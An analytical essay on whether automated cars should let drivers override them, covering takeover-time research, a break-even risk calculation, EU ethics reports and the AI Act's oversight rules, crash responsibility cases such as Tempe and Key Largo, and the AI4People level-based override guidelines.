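*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (2023) uses Lu's division of driver-initiated takeovers into optional and compulsory ones. A driver might make an optional takeover because she wants to overtake, and a compulsory one because she believes she has to. Only compulsory takeovers are safety overrides. Like most research in the field, however, the study deals with takeovers that the car requests.

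In the data that Zhang and colleagues collected, only 34 of the 520 average takeover times come from conditions without a takeover request, where a hazard alone had to alert the driver. These drivers intervened after 2.40 seconds on average, compared with 2.75 seconds for drivers who received a request. But when a single study tested both conditions, the request made drivers 0.58 seconds faster. The discrepancy probably arises because the cars without requests were mostly level 2 cars, whose drivers were already supposed to be watching the road. The 2.40-second average therefore probably understates how long a driver absorbed in a film would take to intervene without a request.

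Zhang and colleagues also excluded experiments in which the obstacle appeared and the takeover request sounded at different times. In one of these, drivers could see the obstacle three seconds before the request. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of reaction times, because researchers could not tell whether the obstacle or the request had prompted drivers to act. But it also removes cases in which a driver might have overridden the car before the request.

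Experiments that stage a hazard the system cannot handle have another limitation, which larger samples would not fix. Everyone who takes over in such an experiment is right to do so, so it can measure how well people intervene when they need to, but not how often they would intervene when the system was coping safely. Measuring that would require long, uneventful drives in a car that sometimes appears to be making a mistake but isn't.

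*The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing* (2018), one of the first studies of drivers who take over by choice, compared how drivers began overtaking after driving by hand, with partial automation, and with conditional automation (level 3). Overtaking is a common reason to want the controls back, but drivers can wait for a good moment to do it, so their performance is weak evidence of how they would perform in an emergency.

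Older work suggests some reasons why people step in. In an experiment that Bainbridge quotes, operators were content to leave most of the work to a computer when there was little to do, but overrode it much more often when they were busy. If drivers behave similarly, they will intervene most in dense traffic, where a mistaken swerve is most likely to hit somebody. Bainbridge also knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. She links this to the operators' wish to keep their skills rather than to any fault in the machine.

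### Overrides that nobody intended

Drivers could turn the automation in the BMW simulator on and off with a button, but it also turned off as soon as they steered or braked, whether or not they meant to take control.

Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate only if the steering wheel had turned by at least 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved through 10 per cent of its travel, and other researchers still use these limits. They are a sensible way to time a driver's first deliberate action after a takeover request. They were not designed to detect whether a driver who has heard no request intends to take over, and an accidental knock could easily turn the wheel by more than 2 degrees. Experiments on requested takeovers do not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

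### Evidence from real cars

Only five of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues combined used a real car. Liang and colleagues warn that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. They cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Each company's average time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average from the experiments.

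The drivers are probably a large part of the reason. Manufacturers usually test their cars with trained staff, who watch the road throughout their shift with their hands close to the wheel. They know the system's weaknesses, expect it to fail and have instructions to intervene early. An owner using a level 3 system may be watching a film and may not have touched the controls for a month. Test drivers should therefore rescue the car more often and do less damage when they intervene needlessly. They may also intervene needlessly more often, since a cautious company would accept many unnecessary takeovers to avoid one crash. A good record among test drivers therefore does not show that an override would be safe when customers use it.

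The case for an override is strongest where the car gives its warning too late. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and began to leave their lanes. One requested a takeover 0.56 seconds before crossing the lane line, and the other 0.47 seconds before. At 110 km/h, a car travels 14 to 17 metres in that time, and hardly anyone can react so quickly. A driver who had been watching could have seen the trouble coming and steered in time, but only if she was allowed to take control before the car requested it.

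But drivers do not always use an override when they have one. In May 2016 a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, a level 2 system, drove into a lorry trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Banks and colleagues recount that he did not try to avoid the trailer, although he could have braked or steered at any time. Investigators found that the car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip. Banks and colleagues draw on the design researcher Donald Norman's observation that automation is most dangerous when it works reliably most of the time, because people stop watching it. They conclude that the driver should stay involved at all times, which is a defensible rule for level 2 but would defeat the purpose of level 3.

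They also cite research finding that most errors occur in the seconds just after a takeover. A driver who intervenes unnecessarily takes on that risk by choice.

It would take a great deal of driving to learn from crash statistics whether overrides do more good than harm. Banks and colleagues quote a calculation that an automated vehicle would have to cover 725,000 miles without incident to show with 99 per cent confidence that it crashes less often than human drivers. For fatal crashes the figure is 300 million miles. Even a very good crash record for driverless cars would not isolate the effect of an override. That would require comparing similar cars on similar roads, with and without an override, and emergency overrides make up only a tiny part of all driving.

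### When an override lowers the risk

Even without such a comparison, one can work out the conditions under which overriding would make a car safer. Suppose that drivers override a system many times, and that in a share *p* of these cases the car was about to crash. In those cases, the override lowers the probability of a crash by *B*. In the remaining 1 − *p*, the car was not about to crash, and the override raises the probability by *C*.

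On average, an override then removes *pB* from the risk and adds (1 − *p*)*C*. It lowers the risk overall only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The values in the table are illustrative and do not come from any of the experiments. Each cell gives the share of overrides that must be justified for overriding to do more good than harm.

| | *C* = 0.01 | *C* = 0.05 | *C* = 0.2 |
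|---|---|---|---|
| *B* = 0.6 | 1.6% | 7.7% | 25% |
| *B* = 0.3 | 3.2% | 14.3% | 40% |
| *B* = 0.1 | 9.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The top left cell might describe an attentive driver on a quiet road who brakes gently because she is unsure what the car has seen. Her interventions do slightly more good than harm even if 98 of 100 are unnecessary. The bottom right cell is closer to a driver who looks up from a tablet in heavy traffic and wrenches the wheel. She seldom prevents the crash and quite often causes one, so two out of three of her interventions would have to be justified to make up for the harm. The experiments by Gold and colleagues give some reason to think that distraction pushes drivers towards the bottom right cell, since their subjects manoeuvred harshly and mostly did not check the blind spot, but they do not provide values for *B* or *C*.

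Whether an override makes a car safer therefore depends on the driver's attention, the traffic and what she does. Braking has a lower *C* than swerving in many situations, though Gold and colleagues note that sudden, unnecessary braking endangers the vehicles behind.

The three quantities also affect one another. A driver who intervenes at the first odd movement has plenty of time but is usually wrong. Waiting until she is certain makes her right more often, which raises *p*, but may leave her too little time to prevent anything, which lowers *B*.

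The balance also shifts as the system improves, so an override that makes an early model safer can make its successor less safe. Suppose that over some distance drivers override a car 100 times, and 20 of these cases are real emergencies. With *B* at 0.6 and *C* at 0.05, the overrides prevent 12 crashes and cause 4. Engineers then improve the system so that only 2 of the emergencies remain, but drivers still make the same 80 unnecessary interventions. The overrides now prevent about 1 crash and still cause 4. This calculation assumes that drivers intervene as well as before, but if Bainbridge is right about fading skills, they would probably get worse.

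The calculation treats all crashes as equal. A driver who avoids a piece of tyre and hits a motorcyclist has exchanged one crash for a far worse one. The formula still works if *B* and *C* stand for expected harm, with serious injuries counting for more than dents.

The share *p* is the hardest of these numbers to find. A carmaker could estimate it by replaying recorded overrides in a simulation where the driver doesn't take over. The estimate would depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and the carmaker has an interest in the result, so an outside check would be valuable.

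### Cars that override their drivers

If people make mistakes when they overrule a car, a designer might instead let the car overrule them. Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, tested this at Bosch as part of a publicly funded German project. The person drives by hand while the car's sensors continue monitoring. If the car detects an imminent crash and finds a way to avoid it, it takes control without warning, because there is no time to give one, and returns control afterwards. Maurer and colleagues argue that a car that can predict and prevent a crash is ethically obliged to intervene.

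The 24 participants each drove two routes in a simulator. On one, a police car sped across a junction just as the driver set off, and the system braked and steered slightly to avoid it. On the other, the experimenters distracted the drivers with a phone task so that they missed a turn, and the system braked hard and turned for them. Half the participants heard a beep when the car intervened, and the other half heard a spoken explanation.

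Of the 24 drivers, 23 wanted the system that prevents a crash. They were divided over the one that corrects a wrong turn, and one driver said it felt like an emergency. When the car took the missed turn for them, drivers resisted by steering against it, braking or pressing the accelerator. When it prevented a crash with the police car, they did not resist, but most kept their foot on the accelerator throughout.

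If the car had treated pressure on the accelerator as an instruction to return control, it would have ended many of these rescues partway through, although the drivers had probably not decided to override it. A car that can overrule its driver needs a rule for how to respond when the driver resists, and the same foot movement may be an objection or a habit. Some participants were unsure when they could drive again after the intervention, and one asked the car for permission.

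Participants were enthusiastic about the system, but when a questionnaire asked more abstractly about trust and control, only 8 of the 24 were willing to hand control to the car in critical situations. Ten said it would depend, and six preferred to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues take this as a sign that people do not yet have a settled idea of their role in such a car. The question may also have sounded like giving up control permanently, whereas the rescue had lasted a few seconds and had obviously worked. The sample was small and came from Bosch and a nearby university, and almost all participants described themselves as keen on technology.

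The German ethics commission's objection to machines that give orders is weak when a car brakes for a crossing police car, because braking also protects the people in the police car. The objection applies better to the missed turn, where nobody was in danger and the car imposed its own route.

The break-even calculation also applies here, with the roles reversed. *p* becomes the share of the car's interventions in which the driver was about to crash, and *C* the risk that the car adds by intervening when she had the situation under control. In the police-car scenario, the car never intervened by mistake. Asked what they would do after the technology had behaved erratically, 14 participants said they would stop using it and two said they would carry on.

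## Human control and responsibility in European ethics reports, 2018–2021

The European ethics reports of 2018 to 2021 focus mainly on keeping people in charge of the machine and answerable for what it does. They say little about whether overrides prevent more crashes than they cause. Human control and responsibility are a separate reason for an override, which crash statistics alone cannot refute, because a person who cannot intervene can hardly be responsible for how the car drives.

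### How human oversight came to head the list

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to write ethics guidelines for every kind of AI system. In its draft of December 2018, the AI HLEG listed ten requirements in alphabetical order to stress that they were equally important. They included human oversight, under the title "Governance of AI Autonomy", and respect for human autonomy. The oversight requirement included a rule that users, particularly at work, must be free to depart from the system's choices or recommendations. The autonomy requirement was mostly about manipulation, such as systems that nudge people towards choices they would not otherwise make.

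In the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), the group reduced the ten requirements to seven, merged these two and put "human agency and oversight" first, though it still regarded all the requirements as equally important. The new order probably follows from a change in the order of the group's ethical principles. Autonomy came third in the draft, after doing good and avoiding harm, but first in the final version, because the group now followed the order of rights in the EU Charter.

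The European Commission summarises the requirement as empowering people to make informed decisions, with oversight through "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, and human-in-command approaches". A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. The expert group thought this was often neither possible nor desirable, and it is impossible for a car that corrects its steering many times a second. A human on the loop intervenes during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system, which *can* include the ability to override it.

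A driver who can switch the system off is in command in this sense, and so is a robotaxi company that keeps its fleet in the garage in fog. The guidelines therefore do not require an override in every car. The group also held that the less oversight a human can exercise, the more testing and the stricter governance a system needs. A manufacturer could use this to defend a car without a steering wheel if it had tested the car thoroughly enough.

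### The stop button in the White Paper

The European Commission became more specific in its White Paper *On Artificial Intelligence*, published on 19 February 2020 to prepare for legislation. It proposed human oversight as one of several legal requirements for high-risk AI and gave four examples of the form such oversight could take. One was the ability to monitor a system in operation, intervene in real time and deactivate it. The Commission illustrated this with the case where "a stop button or procedure is available in a driverless car", for use when a human judges that the car is not operating safely.

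This is a stop function, and the wording does not specify who may use it, so either a dashboard button or a control-room procedure would fit. The Commission called its list non-exhaustive and wrote that the right type and degree of oversight would depend on how the system is used.

Another of the Commission's four examples of human oversight also concerned a driverless car. Designers could set limits in advance, such as making the car stop operating when poor visibility makes its sensors less reliable, or making it keep a certain distance from the vehicle ahead. The Commission counted this as human oversight, even though nobody intervenes while the car is driving, because a person had decided beforehand what the machine may not do. On that view, a car could be under human oversight throughout a trip that no human could interrupt.

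### How far Article 14 reaches road vehicles

The EU's AI Act of 2024 kept the stop button. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Both requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

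Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles, although it reads as if it had been written for the driverless car in the White Paper. Annex I of the Act lists existing product laws in two sections. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's own requirements for high-risk systems, while those under Section B laws mostly stay with their own regulators. Section B includes the EU's two main regulations on approving new types of vehicle, 2018/858 and 2019/2144, which are items 18 and 19 in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I*. Article 2(2), as amended in July 2026 and reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few of the Act's articles to high-risk systems in Section B products, and Article 14 is not one of them.

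Article 14 affects cars indirectly, through Article 109 of the Act, which adds a paragraph to Regulation 2019/2144. Under that paragraph, when the Commission adopts detailed rules on AI systems that are safety components of vehicles, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, "shall be taken into account". This duty falls on the Commission, not on carmakers. The Commission could take Article 14 into account and still decide that remote staff who can halt a driverless shuttle provide enough oversight. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) therefore told its automotive clients to expect rules specific to their industry.

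The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) cover products under both sections of the annex, so a car's driving system can count as high-risk without having to comply with Article 14. The amendment of 2026 also narrowed the term "safety component". According to recital 7 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it serves only convenience or automation. A self-parking feature might fall outside this definition, but a motorway driving system has to avoid collisions, so its maker would struggle to argue that it serves only convenience.

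Even if Article 14 applied in full, it would be poorly suited to private cars. It provides for oversight by people whom a "deployer" has assigned to the task, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The definition covers a robotaxi company with a control room but probably not a woman driving her own car to the office.

The German carmakers' association, the VDA, objected in a position paper on the AI Act that requiring continuous human monitoring could complicate the adoption of automated driving. Such a requirement would defeat the purpose of level 3 automation, but Article 14 is more flexible, since oversight has to suit the system's level of autonomy and context of use.

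### The responsibility argument for an override

Suppose a level 3 car hits a cyclist while the woman in the driver's seat is watching a film. Most people would want somebody to answer for it. An advocate of the override can argue that people are responsible only for what they can control. If the woman cannot overrule the car, she controls nothing. The engineers were far away and could not have foreseen this particular cyclist, so perhaps nobody is to blame. If she has an override, she could have prevented the crash.

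A working override does not prove that the user could have intervened, because she may have had no real opportunity to use it. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin made this point in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), where they asked whether the law may hold users liable because they have a duty to watch the road and intervene. They argued that blaming a death on a user's inattention is a form of defamation if she never had a real chance to prevent it. The duty is therefore legitimate only if users have that chance, and takeover experiments suggest that in many emergencies they do not.

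Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also saw that a duty to intervene would deprive users of much of the benefit of automation, since a blind person could not use such a car alone and a tired person could not sleep in it. They preferred a scheme in which users have no duty to intervene, and possibly no means of doing so, but still pay for the harm. They rejected making each user answer for her own car's crashes, because all users take much the same risk and whose car hits someone is a matter of luck. Users should instead share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would compensate victims without an override, although it would not satisfy people who want someone to blame.

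In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, whose autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic in 2009 when ice blocked the speed sensors. The crew then lost control, and much of the public discussion focused on their errors. Elish drew attention to how automation had left them with a sudden, confusing task and little recent practice.

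An override could make the driver what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. If a car has an override, the manufacturer can say after any crash that the driver should have used it. But Elish described a tendency and did not claim that every blamed operator is innocent.

### Tracking and tracing in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary.

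The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she was walking into its path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber's system had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking, which prevented the collision in 17 of the 20 variations Volvo simulated.

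Vasquez had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. She turned the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked afterwards. The investigators named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and thought an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, including its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency. Uber had earlier cut the crew from two people to one.

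Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation. The case fits Elish's description in that only the person closest to the crash was convicted. It fits less well because Vasquez had several seconds to act and Uber was paying her to watch. Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance casts some doubt on whether she had a fair chance to act, though it does not excuse looking at a phone.

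A month before the crash, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which offers a way to judge such cases by more than who held the wheel. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a human might press a button without understanding what the weapon would do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions for such control.

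The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The car in Tempe did not meet this condition. Everyone involved had a strong reason to avoid hitting a person in the road, but the system did not respond to it when the person was pushing a bicycle outside a crosswalk. The system did respond to a weaker reason, Uber's wish to avoid false alarms, which delayed the braking.

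The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one human involved in its design or use. This person must be able to understand what the system can do and to see that others may rightly hold them accountable for its effects. Vasquez knew she was supposed to prevent crashes, but it is less clear that she understood how the system would treat a pedestrian it could not classify. The engineers understood the software better but may not have thought of themselves as answerable for a particular death. Managers who had approved both the one-second delay and the reduction to a single operator would be better candidates. If nobody at the company met both parts of the condition, the car was not under meaningful human control, even though a human was at the wheel.

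A steering wheel is therefore not sufficient for meaningful human control, nor is it always necessary. A robotaxi without one would meet both conditions better than the car in Tempe if it braked reliably for anybody in the road and its operating company's safety director understood the system's limits and accepted that she must answer for them. A wheel becomes necessary where the system cannot respond to some important reason and only a person on board can, as in a level 2 car that misses stationary obstacles. Sometimes a lesser control is enough, such as a button that lets a passenger who feels ill make the car pull over.

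The account is a limited guide to overrides. It does not settle whose reasons should prevail when a passenger is in a hurry and a pedestrian is about to cross. It also concerns responsibility more than freedom. A car that responded perfectly to good moral reasons might refuse to let a driver take the wheel on a whim in heavy traffic. The car would arguably be under meaningful human control, but it would deny her the freedom that the German commission had defended.

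### The Commission's expert report of 2020

Santoni de Sio was also rapporteur for a group of 14 independent experts that the European Commission asked to advise on driverless mobility. The group's report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020), makes 20 recommendations, none of which is a general rule that a human must be able to overrule the car.

Under their principle of personal autonomy, automated vehicles should protect people's capacity to decide about their movements and to live by their own idea of a good life. The principle rules out both unreasonable restrictions on where people can go and hidden or aggressive marketing based on their mobility data. A robotaxi that takes its passenger wherever she asks could meet this principle without giving her any control over lane choice or braking.

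In Recommendation 2, Bonnefon and colleagues expect people to misuse automated functions, deliberately or not. They want manufacturers to prevent unsafe use through design, and to give clear and timely guidance on overrides and handovers when a system nears the edge of its operational design domain. They consider all sudden handover requests unsafe. In one simulator study they cite, a system failed just before a curve, leaving participants two seconds to react, and none kept the car on the road. Users still bear some responsibility for obviously incorrect behaviour, but only as far as they had the capacity and a fair opportunity to use the system safely.

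In recommendation 4, the experts give a more specific reason for involving a human. Traffic rules serve safety, but occasionally it is safer to break one, for example by mounting a kerb to let an ambulance pass. Lawmakers could change the rule, or let the car break it and give an explanation afterwards. They could also have the car hand over control so that a human decides whether to break the rule (option (c) in the summary of the recommendations, (b) in the full text). The experts reason that weighing a legal rule against its purpose takes judgement, and that researchers do not yet know how far a machine can exercise it.

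The system starts this handover, so it is not an override. The human need not be in the car, since the experts also mention remote operators and staff who only authorise the manoeuvre. The experts require that the person have enough time and information to decide responsibly, and that nobody be given a task that humans are unsuited to or that they have not been trained for. These conditions are easy to meet when a car is waiting behind a broken-down van and has to cross a solid line, but almost impossible to meet in the last second before a crash.

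In Recommendation 19, Bonnefon and colleagues seek to avoid culpability gaps, in which somebody suffers harm and nobody can fairly be blamed. They are equally opposed to scapegoating, which means blaming people who had no fair capacity and opportunity to avoid the wrong. Their examples include blaming a user for a crash after a split-second handover and blaming an individual developer for her employer's decision.

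Their own remedy for gaps closely resembles tracing. Companies and regulators should ensure that at least one person in the chain from design to use has enough power, knowledge and moral awareness to answer for the outcome. If no such person is available, they should not deploy the technology. This answers the responsibility argument at its strongest point, because it assigns responsibility to somebody who could have acted, without requiring that person to be in the car. The remedy is demanding, however, because in a company with thousands of engineers and several suppliers, each person may understand only a part of the system. Appointing one of them to answer for everything could make that person a scapegoat.

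### The French committee's manual mode

France's national pilot committee for digital ethics, the CNPEN, agrees that control cannot mean constant intervention, but it reached a firmer rule. According to its *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021), humans exercise control by choosing between manual and automated driving. The committee infers that users must be free to make this choice, and recommends that private and shared vehicles always have both modes. Bonnefon and colleagues have no equivalent of this rule, which, taken literally, would prohibit selling a private car without a steering wheel.

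The committee would let users pick their destination and a fast or scenic route, but not a sporty driving style, because automated cars must remain predictable to others. It would allow only standardised and certified styles in automated mode. It also wants the car's movement and door locks to follow the user's wishes unless public authorities intervene within a specific legal framework.

For public transport and supervised shared vehicles, the CNPEN says remote operators should be able to take back control at any time "within the constraints of feasibility". But the committee warns that an operator may lose concentration during long quiet periods, or face several incidents at once and act without understanding them. Passengers would have a way to warn the operator, since they might notice a danger that both the system and the operator had missed.

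The committee is less clear about how someone in an unsupervised private car should take over. It mentions a user who wants to stop because a passenger is travel-sick, and asks whether a person busy with something else can take control. It proposes research and special driver training. But it also lists mobility for people who cannot drive among the benefits of automation. If every user of a private automated car needed a driving licence, those people would benefit only if they travelled with a driver. A manual mode restricted to qualified occupants would avoid this problem, but the committee does not say so explicitly.

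The committee objects to the phrase "delegated driving" because people delegate decisions to other people, who then share the responsibility, and a machine cannot take on any responsibility. This is a good reason to look for a responsible human, but it doesn't show that that person should be the user.

### Dividing the blame

Courts can hold both the driver and the manufacturer responsible. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph (97 km/h) and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was standing beside the parked car, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

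McGee had kept his foot on the accelerator, which prevented Autopilot's cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that he had overridden the system and was solely to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned McGee 67 per cent of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent. It set compensatory damages at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla's share was about 43 million, and added 200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla said it would appeal.

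The override was Tesla's main defence in this case, but it also contributed to the crash. McGee triggered it while reaching for a phone, probably without deciding to overrule anything. The drivers in the Bosch simulator who kept a foot on the accelerator during a rescue had behaved similarly. The jury evidently did not think that the driver's power to intervene released the manufacturer from its own duties. One verdict under Florida law is weak evidence of how courts elsewhere would decide, but it shows that a manufacturer can share the blame even when the driver can override the car.

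Neither crash involved a level 3 consumer car. Uber's vehicle was a prototype with a paid operator, and McGee's Tesla was using Autopilot, a level 2 system. Vasquez and McGee both had a duty to watch the road and had stopped watching it. A level 3 driver has no such duty, so the same inattention would not be a fault. The United Kingdom has legislated to protect such drivers from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. The law cannot fairly blame a driver for failing to override the system to avoid a danger that she was not required to see. It could still blame her for ignoring a clear takeover request, or for seizing the wheel without looking and hitting someone.

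## The AI4People guidelines and their override rule for each level, 2021

The European ethics reports gave reasons for keeping people in control, but they mostly did not specify when a car must let the person inside take over. In *AI4People*, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) proposed a rule that bases this on the car's level of automation and the state of the person who wants to take over.

AI4People, launched in February 2018, is a forum where European institutions, companies, civil society organisations and the media discuss the social effects of AI. In 2020 it appointed committees on seven industries, including banking, health care and cars. Christoph Lütge, who had sat on the German ethics commission, chaired the automotive committee. The other members were Franziska Poszler, a doctoral student at Lütge's university in Munich; Aida Joaquin Acosta, who headed a unit in Spain's transport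 ministry; the philosopher David Danks; the lawyer Gail Gottehrer; Lucian Mihet-Popa, a professor of energy technology in Norway; and Aisha Naseer, who managed research on AI ethics at Fujitsu. None of the seven listed a post at a carmaker or at an organisation of disabled people, although the committee cited disabled passengers among its reasons for dropping the override at level 5.

The committee wrote the guidelines for companies and public authorities, to serve as a checklist and perhaps as the basis for a certificate. They cover private cars, lorries, buses and shuttles. The override rule is among the recommendations to carmakers, who could follow it before any law required them to. The committee did not expect many level 4 or level 5 vehicles on the roads soon.

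### From self-determination to an override

Lütge and colleagues base their guidelines on human dignity and five rights, citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They write that one of these, the right to self-determination and liberty, "draws attention to human agency in self-driving cars", and give override options as the example. They do not go on to argue that a person who cannot overrule her car lacks liberty, or explain why choosing the destination would not be liberty enough.

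The AI4People committee admits that the right to self-determination can conflict with the right to life and security. Automation may prevent deaths caused by human error, but it reduces the driver's autonomy, perhaps until she is only a passenger. No technology or policy can maximise every right for everybody, so the committee wants lawmakers to consult the groups involved and then decide which right has priority in which situation. It supports this by quoting the German code's rule on balancing freedom and safety. However, the committee partly ranks the rights itself. In its next guideline it calls safety the prime requirement, and its rule for level 4 puts the car's safety mechanisms ahead of the occupant's wishes.

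The committee also argues that overrides need not be available to everyone at every moment, because autonomy itself requires "informed and deliberate control". A driver who knocks the wheel while reaching for her phone has not exercised her autonomy, and a very drunk driver arguably hasn't either. This argument avoids weighing liberty against lives, but it covers fewer cases. A sober passenger who misjudges a shadow and grabs the wheel acts deliberately, though on bad information. Disqualifying her for that would take away the freedom to make mistakes, which the German commission had defended, so the committee has to appeal to safety to justify stopping her.

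It is also uncertain whether respect for autonomy favours an override at all. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, finds it unclear which of two designs the principle supports. If it means that people should make their own decisions in traffic, human and system have to share control. If it means that people should be free to pursue their own idea of a good life, it may be better to hand over driving altogether, which frees their time and lets people who cannot drive travel.

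One can read the committee's rule as protecting a different kind of autonomy as automation increases, from the driver's control over the driving at level 3 to her freedom to travel without driving at level 5. The committee does not put it this way, but this reading makes the rule more coherent than the committee's own short derivation does.

### The rule and its reasons

| Situation | Override |
|---|---|
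| Up to and including level 3 | Works at any time |
| Level 4 | Works only when it does not affect or undermine the car's safety mechanisms, for instance after a time lag |
| Level 5 | Not necessary |
| Impaired driver, for example after drinking | The car limits it and first asks for confirmation |

Lütge and colleagues give no separate reason for the override at levels up to 3, though the obvious one is that these systems depend on the driver. Taken literally, the rule also lets a driver at level 0 cancel automatic emergency braking at any moment. The driver could even do so by accident, since most of the drivers in tests by Maurer and colleagues kept a foot on the accelerator while the car was intervening to prevent a crash.

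For level 4, the committee argues that an immediate intervention would disrupt the "inherent logic and longer-term plan completion" of a properly working car, and so might endanger everyone involved. Suppose the car is changing lanes into a gap behind a lorry. It has predicted where the lorry and the car behind will be in three seconds and set its speed to match. Someone who takes the wheel halfway through would be between two lanes, at a speed the system chose for a manoeuvre she may not know about.

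This is a good reason for caution, but it does not explain why the line falls between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system also plans ahead, and interrupting it halfway through a lane change is just as awkward. The committee could have defended its line by arguing that drivers are more likely to have to intervene at level 3, so a larger share of their overrides should be justified under the break-even calculation.

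The paper gives four reasons against an override at level 5. An override could exclude people who are too young, old or disabled to drive or who have no licence. Those who did take control might be out of practice. The override might give occupants the impression that the system could fail. It would also limit designers, who could otherwise make the interior more comfortable.

The argument about trust is the weakest, because a level 5 system can fail and passengers would be right to think so. Elsewhere the committee blames crashes on drivers who relied too much on automation, and it wants companies to teach people what their cars cannot do. Removing a control so that passengers do not think about failure would work against that advice.

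According to an endnote to the level 5 rule, an override need not be a wheel and pedals, as in present-day driving, and could use an interface that preserves the advantages of automation, such as accessibility. A large stop button requires no licence or recent practice and takes up very little room. The four reasons therefore count against a steering wheel at level 5 much more than against a stop function. The rule treats an override as unnecessary but does not forbid manufacturers from fitting one. Even so, Lütge's position had changed since 2017, when he said in an interview that people must be able to deactivate automated control.

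An interface of this kind could also let passengers change the route, which Fossa considers important for autonomy. A woman might want her car to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, unless she is rushing to a hospital. She can't enter every such exception into the settings beforehand, so she needs a way to intervene during the trip. With an ordinary navigation system, she can ignore the directions and take another road, but an automated car drives the route itself. A level 5 car with no way to change its route would restrict her more than the committee seems to have intended.

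### What carmakers and lawmakers have to add

A driver also has to know when to use an override. The committee's original 2020 report, published by AI4People, illustrates this with a crash that the journal version omits. In 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot crashed and caught fire, and its driver died. American investigators blamed both the system's limits and the driver, who relied on it too much and failed to respond, probably because of a game on a phone. Tesla held that drivers of a level 2 car must always be ready to intervene. The committee concluded that a stop button is not enough and that companies must also train drivers to know when to press it.

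Lütge and colleagues therefore recommend that cars monitor their drivers, for example with a camera that estimates alertness from the driver's face or a sensor that measures the force of her hands on the wheel. Before a trip, the car could ask whether she has drunk alcohol or taken drugs. They do not limit continuous monitoring to particular levels. At level 4, a car that kept waking its passenger would spoil much of the benefit of automation, although it might still need to check whether she is drunk before letting her drive.

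The AI4People guidelines set no figure for the handover window, the time a driver has to resume driving after a takeover request, because researchers had not agreed on a comfortable one. Each company should instead document why it chose its own. Cars could also use aggregated traffic data on how fast drivers respond to adjust the window, down to a safe minimum. This approach is reasonable given how widely takeover times vary. But researchers have recommended warnings of anything from 5 to 15 seconds, so a company could find support for almost any window in that range. The committee doesn't ask companies to justify the length of the level 4 lag, although the same argument applies to it.

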